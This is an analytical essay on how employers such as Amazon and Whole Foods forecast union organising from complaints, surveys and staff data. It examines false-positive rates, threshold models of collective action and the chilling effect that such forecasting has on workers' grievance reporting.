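Blacklists started with names, but a modern employer is more likely to start with a site and identify individuals later. In training documents that Sagan saw, for example, Amazon asks managers to identify "informal leaders" among the staff and talk to them often, in the hope that they will volunteer useful information. The documents add that these people can be "leveraged to share facts about the union" with their coworkers.

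A union organiser drawing a power map looks for the workers whom others listen to, and managers who identify influential staff tend to find the same people. Identifying them is ordinary management, and a supervisor introducing a new rota would also start with them. The documents forbid threats and spying, and they do not tell managers to punish informal leaders. But a manager who has identified these workers for a harmless reason still knows whom to worry about when the site's score falls.

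Atlas could shorten the search for organisers, because managers can examine the group behind a discussion. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 people in a building are organising. A manager who picks a worker at random has a 1% chance of picking an organiser. If the complaints come from a loading dock of 40 people, and five of the 20 organisers work there, a random pick from the dock has about a 13% chance. If they come from a team of four that includes at least one organiser, the chance is at least 25%. In each case, no computer has rated individual workers.

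Averages can also reveal an individual's answer. If a team of six averages 4.0 out of 5 on a question about morale, their scores total 24. If one person then leaves, the other five answer as before, and the average rises to 4.4, the new total is 22, so the person who left must have answered 2. Survey companies often hide results for very small groups for this reason, but a manager can get around the rule by comparing two larger groups that differ by one person.

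### How often a forecast would be wrong

Suppose an employer runs a model on every worker at a site of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are organisers. The base rate, the share of people with the trait, is then 2%. The model correctly flags 80% of the organisers and wrongly flags 10% of everybody else. These accuracy figures are assumptions, and fairly generous ones for predicting something people are hiding.

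The model flags 16 of the 20 organisers and misses four. It also flags 10% of the other 980 workers, which is 98 people. The employer therefore has a list of 114 names, and about six out of seven people on it are not organisers.

If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of organisers caught and *w* the share of other workers wrongly flagged, the proportion of flagged workers who are organisers is:

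*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates. The employer can make the model stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 2% of non-organisers, but it will usually catch fewer organisers too. If it catches half of them, it produces a shorter, more accurate list of 10 organisers and about 20 others, so 34% of the names are right.

The table adds two cases, both using the first model. In one, the drive is well advanced and 200 of the 1,000 workers are active supporters. In the other, the employer runs the model at ten sites of 1,000 people each, only one of which has any organisers.

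| Case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 organisers in 1,000; 80% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 organisers in 1,000; 50% caught, 2% wrongly flagged | 10 | about 20 | 34% |
| 200 supporters in 1,000; 80% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 20 organisers in 10,000 across ten sites; 80% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |

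The third row helps to explain why consultants can identify union supporters fairly well in the weeks before a ballot. In Tacoma and Enumclaw more than half of the voters supported the union, so even a crude method would have found many supporters. Any method does worst in the early weeks of a drive, when an employer would most like to know the names. The last row suggests why a company might score its buildings first and look at individuals only where workers seem restless.

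A vendor could truthfully call the first model "90% accurate", since it classifies 898 of the 1,000 workers correctly. But a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. It is more useful to ask the vendor what share of flagged people turned out to be organisers, and how the vendor knows.

A list that is 14% right can still be useful to an employer, because the person wrongly flagged bears most of the harm from the error. If the response is a friendly chat with a supervisor, 114 of them cost the employer little. Even dismissal could be worthwhile. Anna Stansbury estimates that an illegal firing can be worthwhile for the employer if it cuts the probability of unionisation by as little as 0.15% to 2%. If firing a real organiser cut it by 5%, then firing someone with a 14% chance of being one would cut it by 0.7% on average, which is inside that range. This calculation leaves out the anger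 that an unjust dismissal can cause, which may well make unionisation more likely.

A model built on complaints, survey answers and friendships will wrongly flag people who complain and have many friends at work, even if they have never thought about a union. The 98 would therefore not be a random sample of the workforce.

### Why the records are poor

The calculation assumed that somebody knows who the 20 organisers are. In practice, an employer would have to train the model on past cases, and the employer's records contain only the organising that managers noticed. Organisers who kept their organising secret, or gave up after a month, appear there as ordinary workers.

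If managers at a site noticed only eight of its 20 organisers, mostly the loud ones, a model trained on their records would learn to recognise loud organisers. It could then flag all eight and none of the other 12. Checked against the company's own files, it would seem to have caught 100% of organisers, when it had caught 40%. If it did flag one of the other 12, that would look like a mistake in those files. Managers also notice more about people they are already watching, a problem studied far more in policing.

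The blacklist cards show what such records look like when people write them freely. Davidson, the committee's chair, published extracts in *Blacklisting in Employment*. Some entries rest on suspicion ("Not confirmed", "no proof he has a son"). One card contains a man's address, date of birth and trade, and a note that he is somebody's son, but nothing else about his work. At least 500 names come from a single list of people believed to have worked on the extension of London's Jubilee Line, where there had been a dispute. The compilers listed several men because they had been "drawn along by the course of events" there, while describing them as not in the front line.

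Others were classed as organisers because they had annoyed a manager, though they had done nothing a reasonable employer would call trouble. One had taken part in a dispute over several weeks of unpaid wages, another had become his site's safety representative, and a third had told the site manager about safety problems.

Corrections did not help much. In June 1977 the compilers investigated a carpenter and decided he was a strong trade unionist but not a militant, yet recommended that checks on him continue. In 2005 a company turned down a man whose project manager, a friend, objected that he was among the best workers on the site and had never been reprimanded. The company agreed to "note and monitor". The Scottish Affairs Committee described many of the entries as "little more than gossip".

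People had typed gossip of the sort repeated about somebody's girlfriend into IRI's spreadsheet. A numerical rating derived from such notes looks more reliable than the notes themselves.

### What it would take to test a forecast

Employers also try to predict which staff will resign. They know who resigned and when, so they can check each year's forecast for each employee against what happened.

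Union elections offer a weaker version of that. The National Labor Relations Board publishes the totals, so anyone with a site-level forecast can compare it with the result, as with the 58% at Conifer. A serious test would use many elections, including those where the forecast was badly wrong, and would compare the consultants' forecasts with a simple rule, such as counting signed union cards. One leaked forecast that came out right is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many others IRI made or how they turned out.

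An employer cannot check predictions about individual workers against their votes, because the ballot is secret. The organising that matters most to the employer also takes place before any ballot. The only outcomes it can check are visible acts, such as speaking at a rally, so a model validated on those acts has been tested on the people who were easiest to find.

### When unions do the rating

Besides drawing power maps, union organisers commonly rate each worker's support with a number, much as IRI did. If rating people's sympathies is wrong in itself, it is also wrong when unions do it.

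Jane McAlevey, an organiser who helped workers to defeat an IRI campaign at a Philadelphia hospital in 2016, told Motherboard that there is a clear line between the two, because workers offer up their own connections in order to win. This is true of workers who join in, but less so of a colleague whom a friend has marked as a probable "no" on a chart he has never seen. Some workers dislike being charted, and Amazon plays on this in its training documents, warning that a union may use the details on a membership card to turn up at a worker's home. Unifor, the union in question, said that such visits were not part of its effort at Amazon.

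The more convincing difference is what the person holding the list can do with it. If a union wrongly marks someone as a supporter, an organiser wastes an evening, but if an employer makes the same mistake, the worker may lose shifts or a job. The blacklist is a rough test of this argument because some of its cards attribute information to union officials. Several note that the electricians' union "says NO", and another records that a local official of the union had reported the man as militant. The cards are unreliable, so the officials may have said no such thing. If they did, a union's opinion of a worker became harmful once it reached someone who did the hiring. Kerr ran a small office with a card index and could not dismiss anyone himself, because his subscribers controlled the jobs.

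So the power to punish makes most of the difference, though perhaps not all of it. Conifer's consultants seem to have wanted the single mother's vote rather than her dismissal, and because they knew her rent had gone up, they knew which argument would hurt. An employer that had ruled out retaliation could still use such a file, and she would have no way of knowing it had ruled that out.

### When the forecast is right

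Better data would not solve this problem, because even a correct prediction can single out a worker who has done nothing wrong. Accuracy is a fair way to think about detecting fraud, since a bank that reduces its false alarms spares honest customers, and the people it still catches have stolen something.

A correct flag identifies someone who has done nothing wrong and is exercising a legal right or is about to. Of the 114 people on the first list, 98 were flagged by mistake. The other 16 are organisers, and an employer hostile to unions has most reason to move, isolate or dismiss them. A perfect model would flag all 20 organisers and none of the 98. At a site where the whole drive depends on those 20 people, that would be worse for the workforce than the less accurate model, which missed four of them.

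An employer that wanted to find out what was bothering people, without acting against them, could learn it from the complaints without the names. Where an employer has a legitimate need to identify someone in advance, as with the unlawful acts that Balfour Beatty said it feared, it should predict the unlawful act itself, because union activity is a poor guide to it.

The blacklist's compilers sometimes got their facts right. One card that Davidson published describes an electrician who had taken part in "a lot of Trade Union activities" on a site. The writer had no doubt that he was competent but recommended against employing him.

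## How can a forecast stop workers from organising?

A forecast can stop workers from organising through disruption or deterrence. Companies have used disruption, changing who works where or what workers hear so that a union becomes harder to build. A secret blacklist, for example, can keep an electrician off a building site without frightening him, because he does not know that it exists. Deterrence happens when workers hold back because they expect the employer to identify and punish them. A secret forecast can guide disruption but cannot deter anyone, because workers must know of a forecast or suspect that there is one before it can deter them. It can then do so even if it is badly wrong or the employer never made it.

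While Amazon kept the Atlas documents confidential, workers could not fear Atlas itself, though press reports about the company's earlier tools gave them reason to suspect something like it. Since the documents came out, the GMB has called the tools "Orwellian" and said that workers should be "free of the fear of excessive surveillance", according to Novara Media. A union that publicises a forecast to condemn it also tells workers that somebody may be watching them.

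### What an employer can do in secret

An employer that expects a union drive can rearrange its staff before the drive begins. *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures* (Mignucci, 2025), an article in a Columbia University law journal, describes how an automated scheduling system could separate the leader of a drive from her colleagues by changing everyone's shifts. Because the change would affect all the staff, she would find it hard to prove that anyone had singled her out.

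In the campaigns that Reiber and colleagues studied, employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores. They also used cameras and management software to keep people apart, and some workers described spending a whole shift at one station without contact with a colleague. These employers already knew about a campaign. A forecast would let them start earlier, when nobody at the site has reason to connect a new rota with a union.

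Hiring can have a similar effect. In a bargaining unit of 400, organisers need 120 signed cards to petition for a union election in the United States. If the employer hires another 100 people, organisers need 150 cards, and they have to find the extra 30 in a workforce where one person in five is new. Reiber and colleagues suggest that a company that sees a risk of organising on a heat map might also hire and fire faster, so that organisers never build a base, but they do not document a case.

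A forecast can also give managers time to persuade workers before a campaign begins. In training documents that Sagan saw, Amazon reminds managers that workers at a unionised site must pay dues even if they never signed a card. It also expects managers in Alberta and Ontario, where the law gives employers more room to speak, to say that Amazon does not think unions are the best choice for its staff. Workers may well want to hear about dues before they sign. But during an open campaign they also hear the union's reply, and organisers often warn colleagues about what the company will say. If a manager raises the subject months earlier, workers may hear only from the manager.

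None of this requires much new technology. The sociologist Teke Wiggin studied the union drive at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted against a union in 2021. According to The American Prospect (2025), he concluded that Amazon turned its existing management systems into tools against organising. Reiber and colleagues describe one of these systems, the phone app Amazon uses to manage staff, which delivered anti-union messages during the drive. A company that already has such an app and scheduling software needs a forecast only to decide where to use them.

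Workers usually notice when an employer disrupts their organising, even if they never learn of the forecast behind it. When an employer suddenly moves the most outspoken person on the day shift to nights, her colleagues can guess why, and some of them will decide to keep quiet.

### The worker's calculation

Deterrence can be set out as a comparison that each worker makes. She joins if:

expected gain + value of solidarity > chance of being identified and punished × loss

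Suppose a worker would lose $20,000 if she were dismissed, or about 25 weeks of pay at $800 a week, and that joining a union is worth $1,000 to her. She would sign a union card if she thought it carried a 2% chance of dismissal, an expected loss of $400, but not if she thought the chance was 10%, an expected loss of $2,000. She would change her mind at 5%. Hearing about a system that spots organisers can raise her estimate past that point, even if her employer has dismissed no one in the meantime.

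An American union that wins recognition represents everyone in the unit, including those who never signed, so she gains financially from signing only if her card makes a contract more likely. If a contract would be worth $3,000 to her and her card raises the chance of winning it by one percentage point, signing is worth $30 to her on average. Nearly all of the $1,000 therefore has to come from solidarity, which covers loyalty to colleagues, the company of people on the same side and avoiding the discomfort of staying out.

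The economist Timur Kuran made a similar assumption about revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). His model leaves out what a person would gain from the new order, because one individual hardly affects the outcome. Instead, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the loss of integrity from hiding what they think. The rewards include camaraderie, which grows as a movement gains members. An employer that keeps colleagues apart therefore makes joining less rewarding, since few people feel much solidarity with someone they have never spoken to.

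The size of the loss depends partly on the law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Rehire Man Fired for Union Activity, NLRB Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Amazon to reinstate a San Francisco worker with back pay after finding that it had fired him for union activity. If a worker thinks she has an even chance of eventually recovering the whole $20,000, her expected loss from dismissal falls to $10,000, and a 10% chance of dismissal has an expected cost of $1,000, though she still has to pay her rent while she waits. The judge also found that Amazon had excluded another worker from a "learning ambassador" programme because she had organised. Minor penalties like this can also deter workers if they are likely enough. A 30% chance of losing a perk worth $2,000 has an expected cost of $600, which is more than that of a 2% chance of losing the job.

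Strictly, deterrence depends on how much signing adds to a worker's risk of punishment. If a model flags 80% of organisers and 10% of other workers, and the employer punishes one in 20 of those flagged, a worker who organises has a 4% chance of punishment and one who does not has a 0.5% chance. Organising adds 3.5 percentage points, or $700 in expected losses. If the model picked 10% of the staff at random, organising would add no risk, and a worker who knew this would have no reason to hold back. An inaccurate forecast therefore deters workers only as long as they think it is accurate, though someone whose employer tracks every item she scans may readily believe that the employer can also spot an organiser.

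### How one transfer can stop a drive

The calculation changes as others join, because an employer finds it harder to punish 50 people than one. Suppose workers believe there is a 50% chance that the employer will fire one signer at random. The worker who values joining at $1,000 will sign once ten others have, because her own risk is then about 4.5% and her expected loss is $909. If a rumour about forecasting raises that chance to 55%, she will wait until eleven others have signed.

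A person's threshold, a term from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, is the number of others who must join before she does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines it as the point at which the perceived benefits of joining first exceed the perceived costs. Granovetter's main example was riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes, and he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

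Suppose 100 workers have thresholds from 0 to 99, one worker at each. The worker with threshold 0 signs a union card without waiting for anybody. That card is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to sign, those two cards are enough for the worker with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

Now suppose the employer transfers the worker with threshold 5 before the drive starts. The first five people still sign, but the next person will sign only after six others have, so signing stops at five cards, far short of the 30 needed for an election. The other 94 would all have signed if that worker had stayed. A manager who saw the five cards would probably conclude that hardly anybody wanted a union. Granovetter warned against this error because two nearly identical groups can behave quite differently, which makes the outcome a poor guide to what their members want.

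Deterrence can do more damage. A worker's threshold is the number of coworkers who must act before that worker joins in. If fear raises every threshold by one, even the boldest worker waits for someone else to go first, so nobody starts organising.

In this chain, the employer does not need to know who the organisers are. Moving any of the 30 people with thresholds below 30 stops the drive before the petition, so a transfer picked at random has a 30% chance of working. Moving the worker with threshold 60 would stop the drive only after 60 people had signed, too late to prevent the petition.

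### How much slack a drive has

The 30% figure is a reason to distrust the example. Warehouse workers often leave their jobs, and if a single departure ended a drive that frequently, hardly any site with high turnover would organise.

The chain is fragile because it has only one person at each threshold. Suppose that two workers have each threshold from 0 to 49. If the employer transfers one of the pair with threshold 5, the ten people below them still sign, then the other member of the pair, and so on until all 99 have signed. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition. For signing to continue, the number of people whose thresholds have been met must be larger than the number who have already signed. In the single chain it is larger by exactly one at every step, so any gap stops the signing. In the paired group it is larger by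 seven when five people have signed, so losing one person there doesn't stop it.

| What the employer does | One worker at each threshold, 0 to 99 | Two workers at each threshold, 0 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 sign | 100 sign |
| Transfers one worker with threshold 5 | 5 sign | 99 sign |
| Transfers everyone with threshold 0 | Nobody signs | Nobody signs |
| Raises every threshold by one | Nobody signs | Nobody signs |
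| Hires 20 people who will not sign, when thresholds are shares of the workforce | 1 signs | 100 of 120 sign |

The last row applies if workers look at the proportion who have signed rather than the number. With 120 staff, one card is 0.8% of the workforce, so the person waiting for 1% never signs.

Both groups depend on someone going first. A drive with plenty of support can therefore survive losing an ordinary supporter but fail if the employer removes or frightens the two people willing to start it. A paid outside organiser, whom the employer cannot transfer, can do part of their work.

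Real people are also less predictable than those in the model. Some sign on impulse, and others lose their nerve. Macy and Evtushenko added a little of this randomness to simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds clustered around 25. Before that, a quarter of the simulations ended with nearly everyone taking part and the rest failed. The randomness raised participation to 100%, because a few people joined early by chance and brought the number taking part up to other people's thresholds. Outcomes in groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. This suggests that a transfer is unlikely to stop a popular drive in a large warehouse, but could easily stop one in a small department, or among the handful of people who begin a drive anywhere.

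An unfair transfer can also backfire. Granovetter observed that when police arrive in force at a riot, the danger rises for everyone, but some people have more reason to join. If moving the worker with threshold 5 angers the remaining workers enough to lower each of their thresholds by one, the worker who was waiting for six signatures now needs only five, and signing continues until all the remaining workers have signed.

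Nobody can measure thresholds reliably in advance. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 18 Korean villages adopted family planning to predict adoption in five others. The threshold model outperformed standard methods only when the researchers could explain more than half of the variation in the women's thresholds, and some of the information they used may not have been available beforehand. An employer would struggle to do as well with workers who are hiding their views. It could not pick out the worker with threshold 5, so it could only move the people who seemed influential.

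### Knowing that others are willing

In the model, each worker can see how many others have signed. In a secret drive she cannot, and has to take an organiser's word for it. If she does not trust the organiser, being told that 20 others have signed makes her no more likely to sign. Granovetter recognised that many people may have passed their thresholds yet do nothing because nobody's willingness to act is public.

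Even private assurances may not be enough. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) gives the example of two co-workers separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to join her for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear her and still stay on, because neither can tell whether the other heard. Chwe argues that for people to act together, the message has to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. Meetings and rallies create such knowledge because the people there can see each other listening.

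Monitoring can make it harder for workers to find out that others share their discontent. Suppose 60 of the 100 people on a shift say in a company survey that they are fed up. The employer now knows that discontent is widespread, but each worker knows only her own answer. The workers could learn the same thing by talking in the canteen or backing each other's posts on a feedback board, but if they think managers are listening or reading, they may say less and take each other's silence for contentment. Chwe notes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication. An employer that wanted to prevent a union would have a similar reason to worry more about a petition passed round the break room than about two friends grumbling.

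Openly watching everybody also makes each worker less confident that anyone will follow her, because she expects her colleagues to be as afraid as she is. Chwe points out that prisoners in the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a central tower overlooks a ring of cells, can see that the others are under the same watch. Workers in a workplace known for its monitoring are in a similar position.

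Friendships make it easier to know what others think. Chwe argues that a close-knit group spreads news slowly but is good at acting together, because its members know each other's friends and so know what the others know. People may also give more weight to what their friends do. Granovetter gives the example of a person who will join a crowd of 100 once half of it has joined. If 48 people have joined, she holds back. But if 20 of the crowd are her friends, 15 of them have joined, and she gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, she counts 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. An employer could return her count to 48% without dismissing anyone, by moving her to a shift without those friends. Friends who have not joined also count double, so friendships can hold people back too.

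Kuran calls the gap between what people want and what they say in public "preference falsification". He used it to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Many Iranians had hidden their views while the opposition seemed weak, and they joined it quickly once it looked stronger. *Now out of Never* (2011) applies the same idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people's silence had given governments they despised an "aura of invincibility".

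The parallel with a workplace is imperfect, because American workers who get as far as an election vote in secret and can safely express their real preference. Concealment hurts organising earlier, when workers have to sign cards. It also makes the forecast less accurate. If workers know that the employer is scoring their mood and hide their discontent, the records will show a calm site, and a walkout may surprise managers as much as the revolution surprised the CIA.

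A leaked forecast might even help workers to organise. Press published some of the complaints Amazon had recorded at particular warehouses, including safety and leadership problems in Pontiac, Michigan, and suggested that unions might want to look at the company's list. A Pontiac worker who thought she was the only one worried about safety could learn from Amazon's records that others were worried too.

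### Fixing the problem first

An employer can also prevent a union by addressing the complaint that might have led to one. Suppose new fans for a warehouse of 1,000 people cost $30,000, and a union contract would raise pay by $1 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year for each worker, the pay rise would cost $2 million a year. The fans would pay for themselves within a year if they cut the chance of that contract by 1.5 percentage points. A forecast helps the employer decide which warehouse should get the fans.

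Press reports that Amazon recorded complaints at Rock Tavern, New York, about pay, time off in bad weather and shortages of "harnesses, scanners & batteries". An employer concerned only with cost would buy the batteries but not raise pay. A forecast would let it do so before a campaign begins and the legal limits on such improvements apply.

On a generous reading, an employer that fixes a problem flagged by a forecast is simply being responsive, which is how Whole Foods presented its heat map. A worker who wanted a working scanner and had no strong feelings about unions gets what she wanted without paying dues or going through months of conflict.

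On the other reading, the employer is removing the immediate reason to organise in order to keep workers from gaining a lasting voice. A union contract binds the company for a fixed period and lets workers challenge its decisions, while an employer can withdraw a favour whenever it likes. Reiber and colleagues suggest that Amazon could make small improvements and reverse them once the risk had passed, though they do not show that it has done so. They cite Wiggin's finding from Bessemer that an automated system had been denying workers the accommodations they needed, and that Amazon later switched to human review, which weakened the case for a union. The change was a real improvement, but Amazon alone decided to make it and could reverse it.

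The Delta warehouse shows how a union can help workers get better pay. Unifor complained that Amazon had withheld from Delta workers an annual rise that it gave its other workers in British Columbia. The labour board sided with the union in February 2026, and Sagan reports that Amazon has since raised the Delta workers' pay. Without a union, they would have had nobody to bring the case. But recognition has not brought them a contract quickly. Bargaining began in October 2025, and eight months later the two sides were still working with a mediator. Given such delays, a worker who needs a fan this summer might reasonably prefer the concession.

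Concessions do not always work. Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Dodges Leftover Claims in Staten Island Labor Dispute* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board upheld a judge's finding that benefit changes Amazon announced in September 2021, during organising at two Staten Island warehouses, would not have dissuaded workers from unionising. Workers at one of the warehouses voted for a union in April 2022. The benefits were company-wide, though, so this is a weaker test of concessions than a case in which an employer fixes a specific complaint at one site.

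An employer's motive is easiest to see by comparing workplaces with the same complaints but different risks of unionising. Two warehouses may have the same broken fans and the same number of angry posts, but only one may be near a site that has just organised. If the company replaces the fans at both, it is responding to the heat, but if it replaces them only at the warehouse near the organised site, the complaint alone was not enough.

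## What happens to grievance channels when complaints feed the forecast?

A company can't replace a broken fan until it learns about it, usually from a worker's complaint. At a company that forecasts union activity, the same complaint can also count as a sign of unrest. Whole Foods counted calls to its human resources tipline, and Amazon feeds Atlas posts from its feedback board, colleagues' reactions to those posts, and replies to its daily questions. Workers who use any of these grievance channels, or routes for reporting problems at work, may make their site look more likely to organise.

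Employers also use records that workers would hardly think of as complaints, such as the first-aid cases in Atlas. According to techyes' *Amazon whole foods unionization heat map union*, a web copy of a news report, Whole Foods associated a higher risk of unionising with more workers' compensation claims, which injured staff make to cover treatment and lost wages. The company also used surveys that asked staff whether they felt safe, supported and respected.

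### The worker's dilemma

Suppose a packer wants to post on the feedback board that the fans on her line are broken, but she doesn't know who will read the post. The maintenance staff may read it and fix the fans, the employee relations staff may read it and take an interest in who on her line is unhappy, or both may happen. If a manager later asks her about the heat, he could be trying to fix the fans or to find out who is complaining. She therefore learns little from his question and has to rely on what she already believes about the company.

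Suppose working fans are worth $200 to her over the summer, and her post would raise the chance of a repair by 30 percentage points. The post is then worth $60 to her. If she thinks it also raises her risk of losing her job by half a percentage point, and dismissal would cost her $20,000, the expected cost is $100, so she keeps quiet. But if 40 people on the line value the fans as she does, the post would have been worth $2,400 to them together, so her silence makes sense for her but is bad for the group.

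Her colleagues could make a repair more likely by upvoting the post, since a manager with a limited budget will probably start with the complaint that 60 people share. But Atlas also uses upvotes, so their support would make the site look more restless.

She could instead write that it "gets warm sometimes", which is safer but doesn't tell anyone which fan to fix. She could complain on social media, though The American Prospect reports that Teke Wiggin, the sociologist who studied the Bessemer drive, collected accounts from Amazon workers who said they had lost their jobs over posts about working conditions. Or she could complain only to colleagues she trusts, in a private chat. The company then hears nothing, and the workers have begun comparing complaints, which is how a union drive usually starts.

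None of this applies to a worker who has never heard of Atlas and trusts the board. She will post as before.

### Leaving, speaking up and keeping quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Managers can learn from both that something is wrong, but a resignation rarely tells them what. Hirschman also saw that the people who care most may leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics, although loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to speak up.

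Using complaints in a forecast makes complaining riskier but leaves quitting about as risky as before. Atlas also uses turnover, but a worker who has already left has little to fear from her old site's score. Some people who would have complained about the heat may therefore resign instead, and those who cannot afford to may say nothing.

Fear is only one reason workers don't complain. In *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Grittner and Johnson (2020) draw on earlier research to list others: workers may not know their rights, may doubt that complaining will work, or may leave it to someone else because everybody benefits from a repair. An employer that analyses complaints and visibly fixes problems could persuade workers who doubted the process to speak up while frightening others, so reporting could rise or fall overall.

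Confidentiality matters a great deal when the subject is dangerous, and so does the kind of confidentiality. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to hear from their workers. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone and randomly varied how they asked about harassment by supervisors. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment.

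For some workers, the researchers used a method called hard garbling, in which software records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. Suppose it does this to 200 of 1,000 answers, and 40 of the other 800 workers report harassment. The file then contains 240 complaints. A supervisor who gets hold of it cannot tell the real complaints from the automatic ones, which make up five out of six. The employer can still subtract the 200 and work out that 5% of the other workers reported harassment.

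Hard garbling increased reports of physical harassment by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threatening behaviour by 45%. Leaving out the worker's team and supervisor had no significant effect on its own. The workers in Bangladesh seem to have cared more about being able to deny having complained than about how much identifying detail was on file. So workers may not relax just because a forecast rates only buildings. But the workers in Bangladesh were answering questions about harassment, which is riskier to report than a broken fan.

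### Brayne's study of system avoidance

People who fear a record may avoid whoever keeps it. The sociologist Sarah Brayne calls this "system avoidance", and she tested for it among people who had been in contact with the police in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014). The main data came from Add Health, a national survey that has followed Americans since they were at school in the mid-1990s. Of the 15,170 people interviewed between the ages of 18 and 26, about a fifth had at least been stopped by the police, and some had gone to jail.

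Brayne distinguished institutions that must keep formal records, such as hospitals, banks, schools and employers, from volunteer and religious groups, which need not. After controlling for education, race, drug use, criminal behaviour and other factors, she found that people with police contact had 31% higher odds of going without medical care they thought they needed, 19% higher odds of having no bank account, and 31% higher odds of being neither in school nor in work. They were no less likely to volunteer or take part in religious groups.

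Brayne also matched people who had an arrest, conviction or jail term with similar people who did not, which gives the gaps as percentages.

| What people went without | With an arrest, conviction or jail term | Similar people without | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care they needed | 32.1% | 28.2% | 3.9 |
| A bank account | 41.0% | 30.1% | 10.9 |
| Both school and work | 15.7% | 12.6% | 3.1 |
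| Volunteering | 74.8% | 75.3% | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Religious groups | 83.7% | 81.8% | 1.8 (not significant) |

The last two rows make the study more persuasive. If people with police records were simply more withdrawn or disorganised, they should have volunteered less too. Brayne also followed individuals over time and found that those who acquired a record had 48% higher odds of going without medical care afterwards.

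However, nobody asked these people why they stayed away, and Brayne acknowledges that the data do not allow a direct test of their motives. Employers often reject applicants with criminal records, so the work figures may partly reflect exclusion. Exclusion explains the medical care figures less well, because doctors cannot refuse patients over a criminal record and Brayne adjusted for health insurance. Food stamps are a harder case for the theory, because the agencies that issue them keep detailed records, yet people with police contact were no less likely to use them, perhaps because they needed the food.

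Some people respond to scrutiny by speaking up. In *Race, space, and surveillance*, Remster and Kramer (2018) tested Brayne's theory against a rival one. According to The Society Pages, they found avoidance again, but also that people the police had stopped were more likely to attend political rallies or contact officials.

Brayne's study suggests that workers may choose between channels according to whether anyone keeps a record. A worker could stop answering the daily questions but keep complaining in the canteen. Brayne did not study complaints, though, and an arrest is much more frightening than reading that the company scores its warehouses. The closest equivalent at work to someone who has been arrested would be someone with a disciplinary warning on file. The study does not show whether a worker with a clean record would stop using a hotline after hearing about Atlas.

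### What workers themselves report

There is little direct evidence on this question. The closest comes from *Whole Worker Surveillance* (Glaberson, Tucker and Solki, 2026), an illustrated booklet that reports on a survey and interviews with Whole Foods workers. One worker described a tool that managers had introduced to improve food safety and then used mainly to monitor staff performance. The worker ended up on a list for being 75 scans short of an unannounced target.

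Of the 31 respondents who believed Whole Foods monitored their conversations in person, 42% said this made them less likely to raise health and safety issues or stopped them altogether. The figure was 45% for reporting sexual harassment, 52% for raising discrimination and 68% for discussing a union. Among the 37 who believed the company monitored their digital communication, 41% said the same about health and safety issues and 65% about discussing a union.

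These percentages represent very few people, since 42% of 31 is 13 workers. The respondents answered an online survey from a research centre that campaigns against corporate surveillance, and people who resented the monitoring were probably more likely to take part. The survey also asked mainly about talking to coworkers, so a worker who spoke less in the break room may still have used the tipline. The answers support the claim that some workers hold back, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

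Amazon could produce much better evidence by comparing the number of posts at each site before and after workers heard about the Atlas documents, which became public in 2026. It has not published such a comparison.

### When a safety complaint carries another risk

The best evidence on how workers behave comes from American immigration enforcement. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as officials of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, called construction workers at an air base in North Carolina to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested undocumented workers who came. Grittner and Johnson show that complaints to OSHA then fell sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and stayed roughly flat elsewhere.

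They then studied Secure Communities, a programme that required local agencies to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so they could compare areas and industries before and after. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% and raised serious injuries by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. OSHA was independent of the immigration authorities throughout, so workers were reacting to what they feared might happen to a complaint.

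In a later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) conclude that employers probably spent less on safety because they expected fewer complaints. The 2020 draft found no effect in unionised workplaces, where a union could file complaints anonymously for its members. *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), Confined Space's summary of the later version, says more cautiously that union members were "largely shielded".

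The comparison is limited because deportation is a far worse threat than a manager's attention, and these workers were complaining to a regulator rather than to their employer. The researchers also had no figures on the ethnic make-up of individual workplaces, so they used the shares for each industry in each county. But their work shows that a threat from outside a complaints system can make workers stop using it, and that people can get hurt as a result.

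### What the employer loses

An employer that frightens workers out of reporting hazards loses a cheap source of safety information. Suppose one warehouse has 60 hazards and another has 30, and workers at both report half of them. Managers receive 30 reports from the first and 15 from the second. If workers at the first warehouse learn that the employer uses their complaints to predict union organising, and begin to report only one hazard in five, managers receive 12 reports from there. The more dangerous warehouse now looks safer, and head office may spend its repair budget on the other one.

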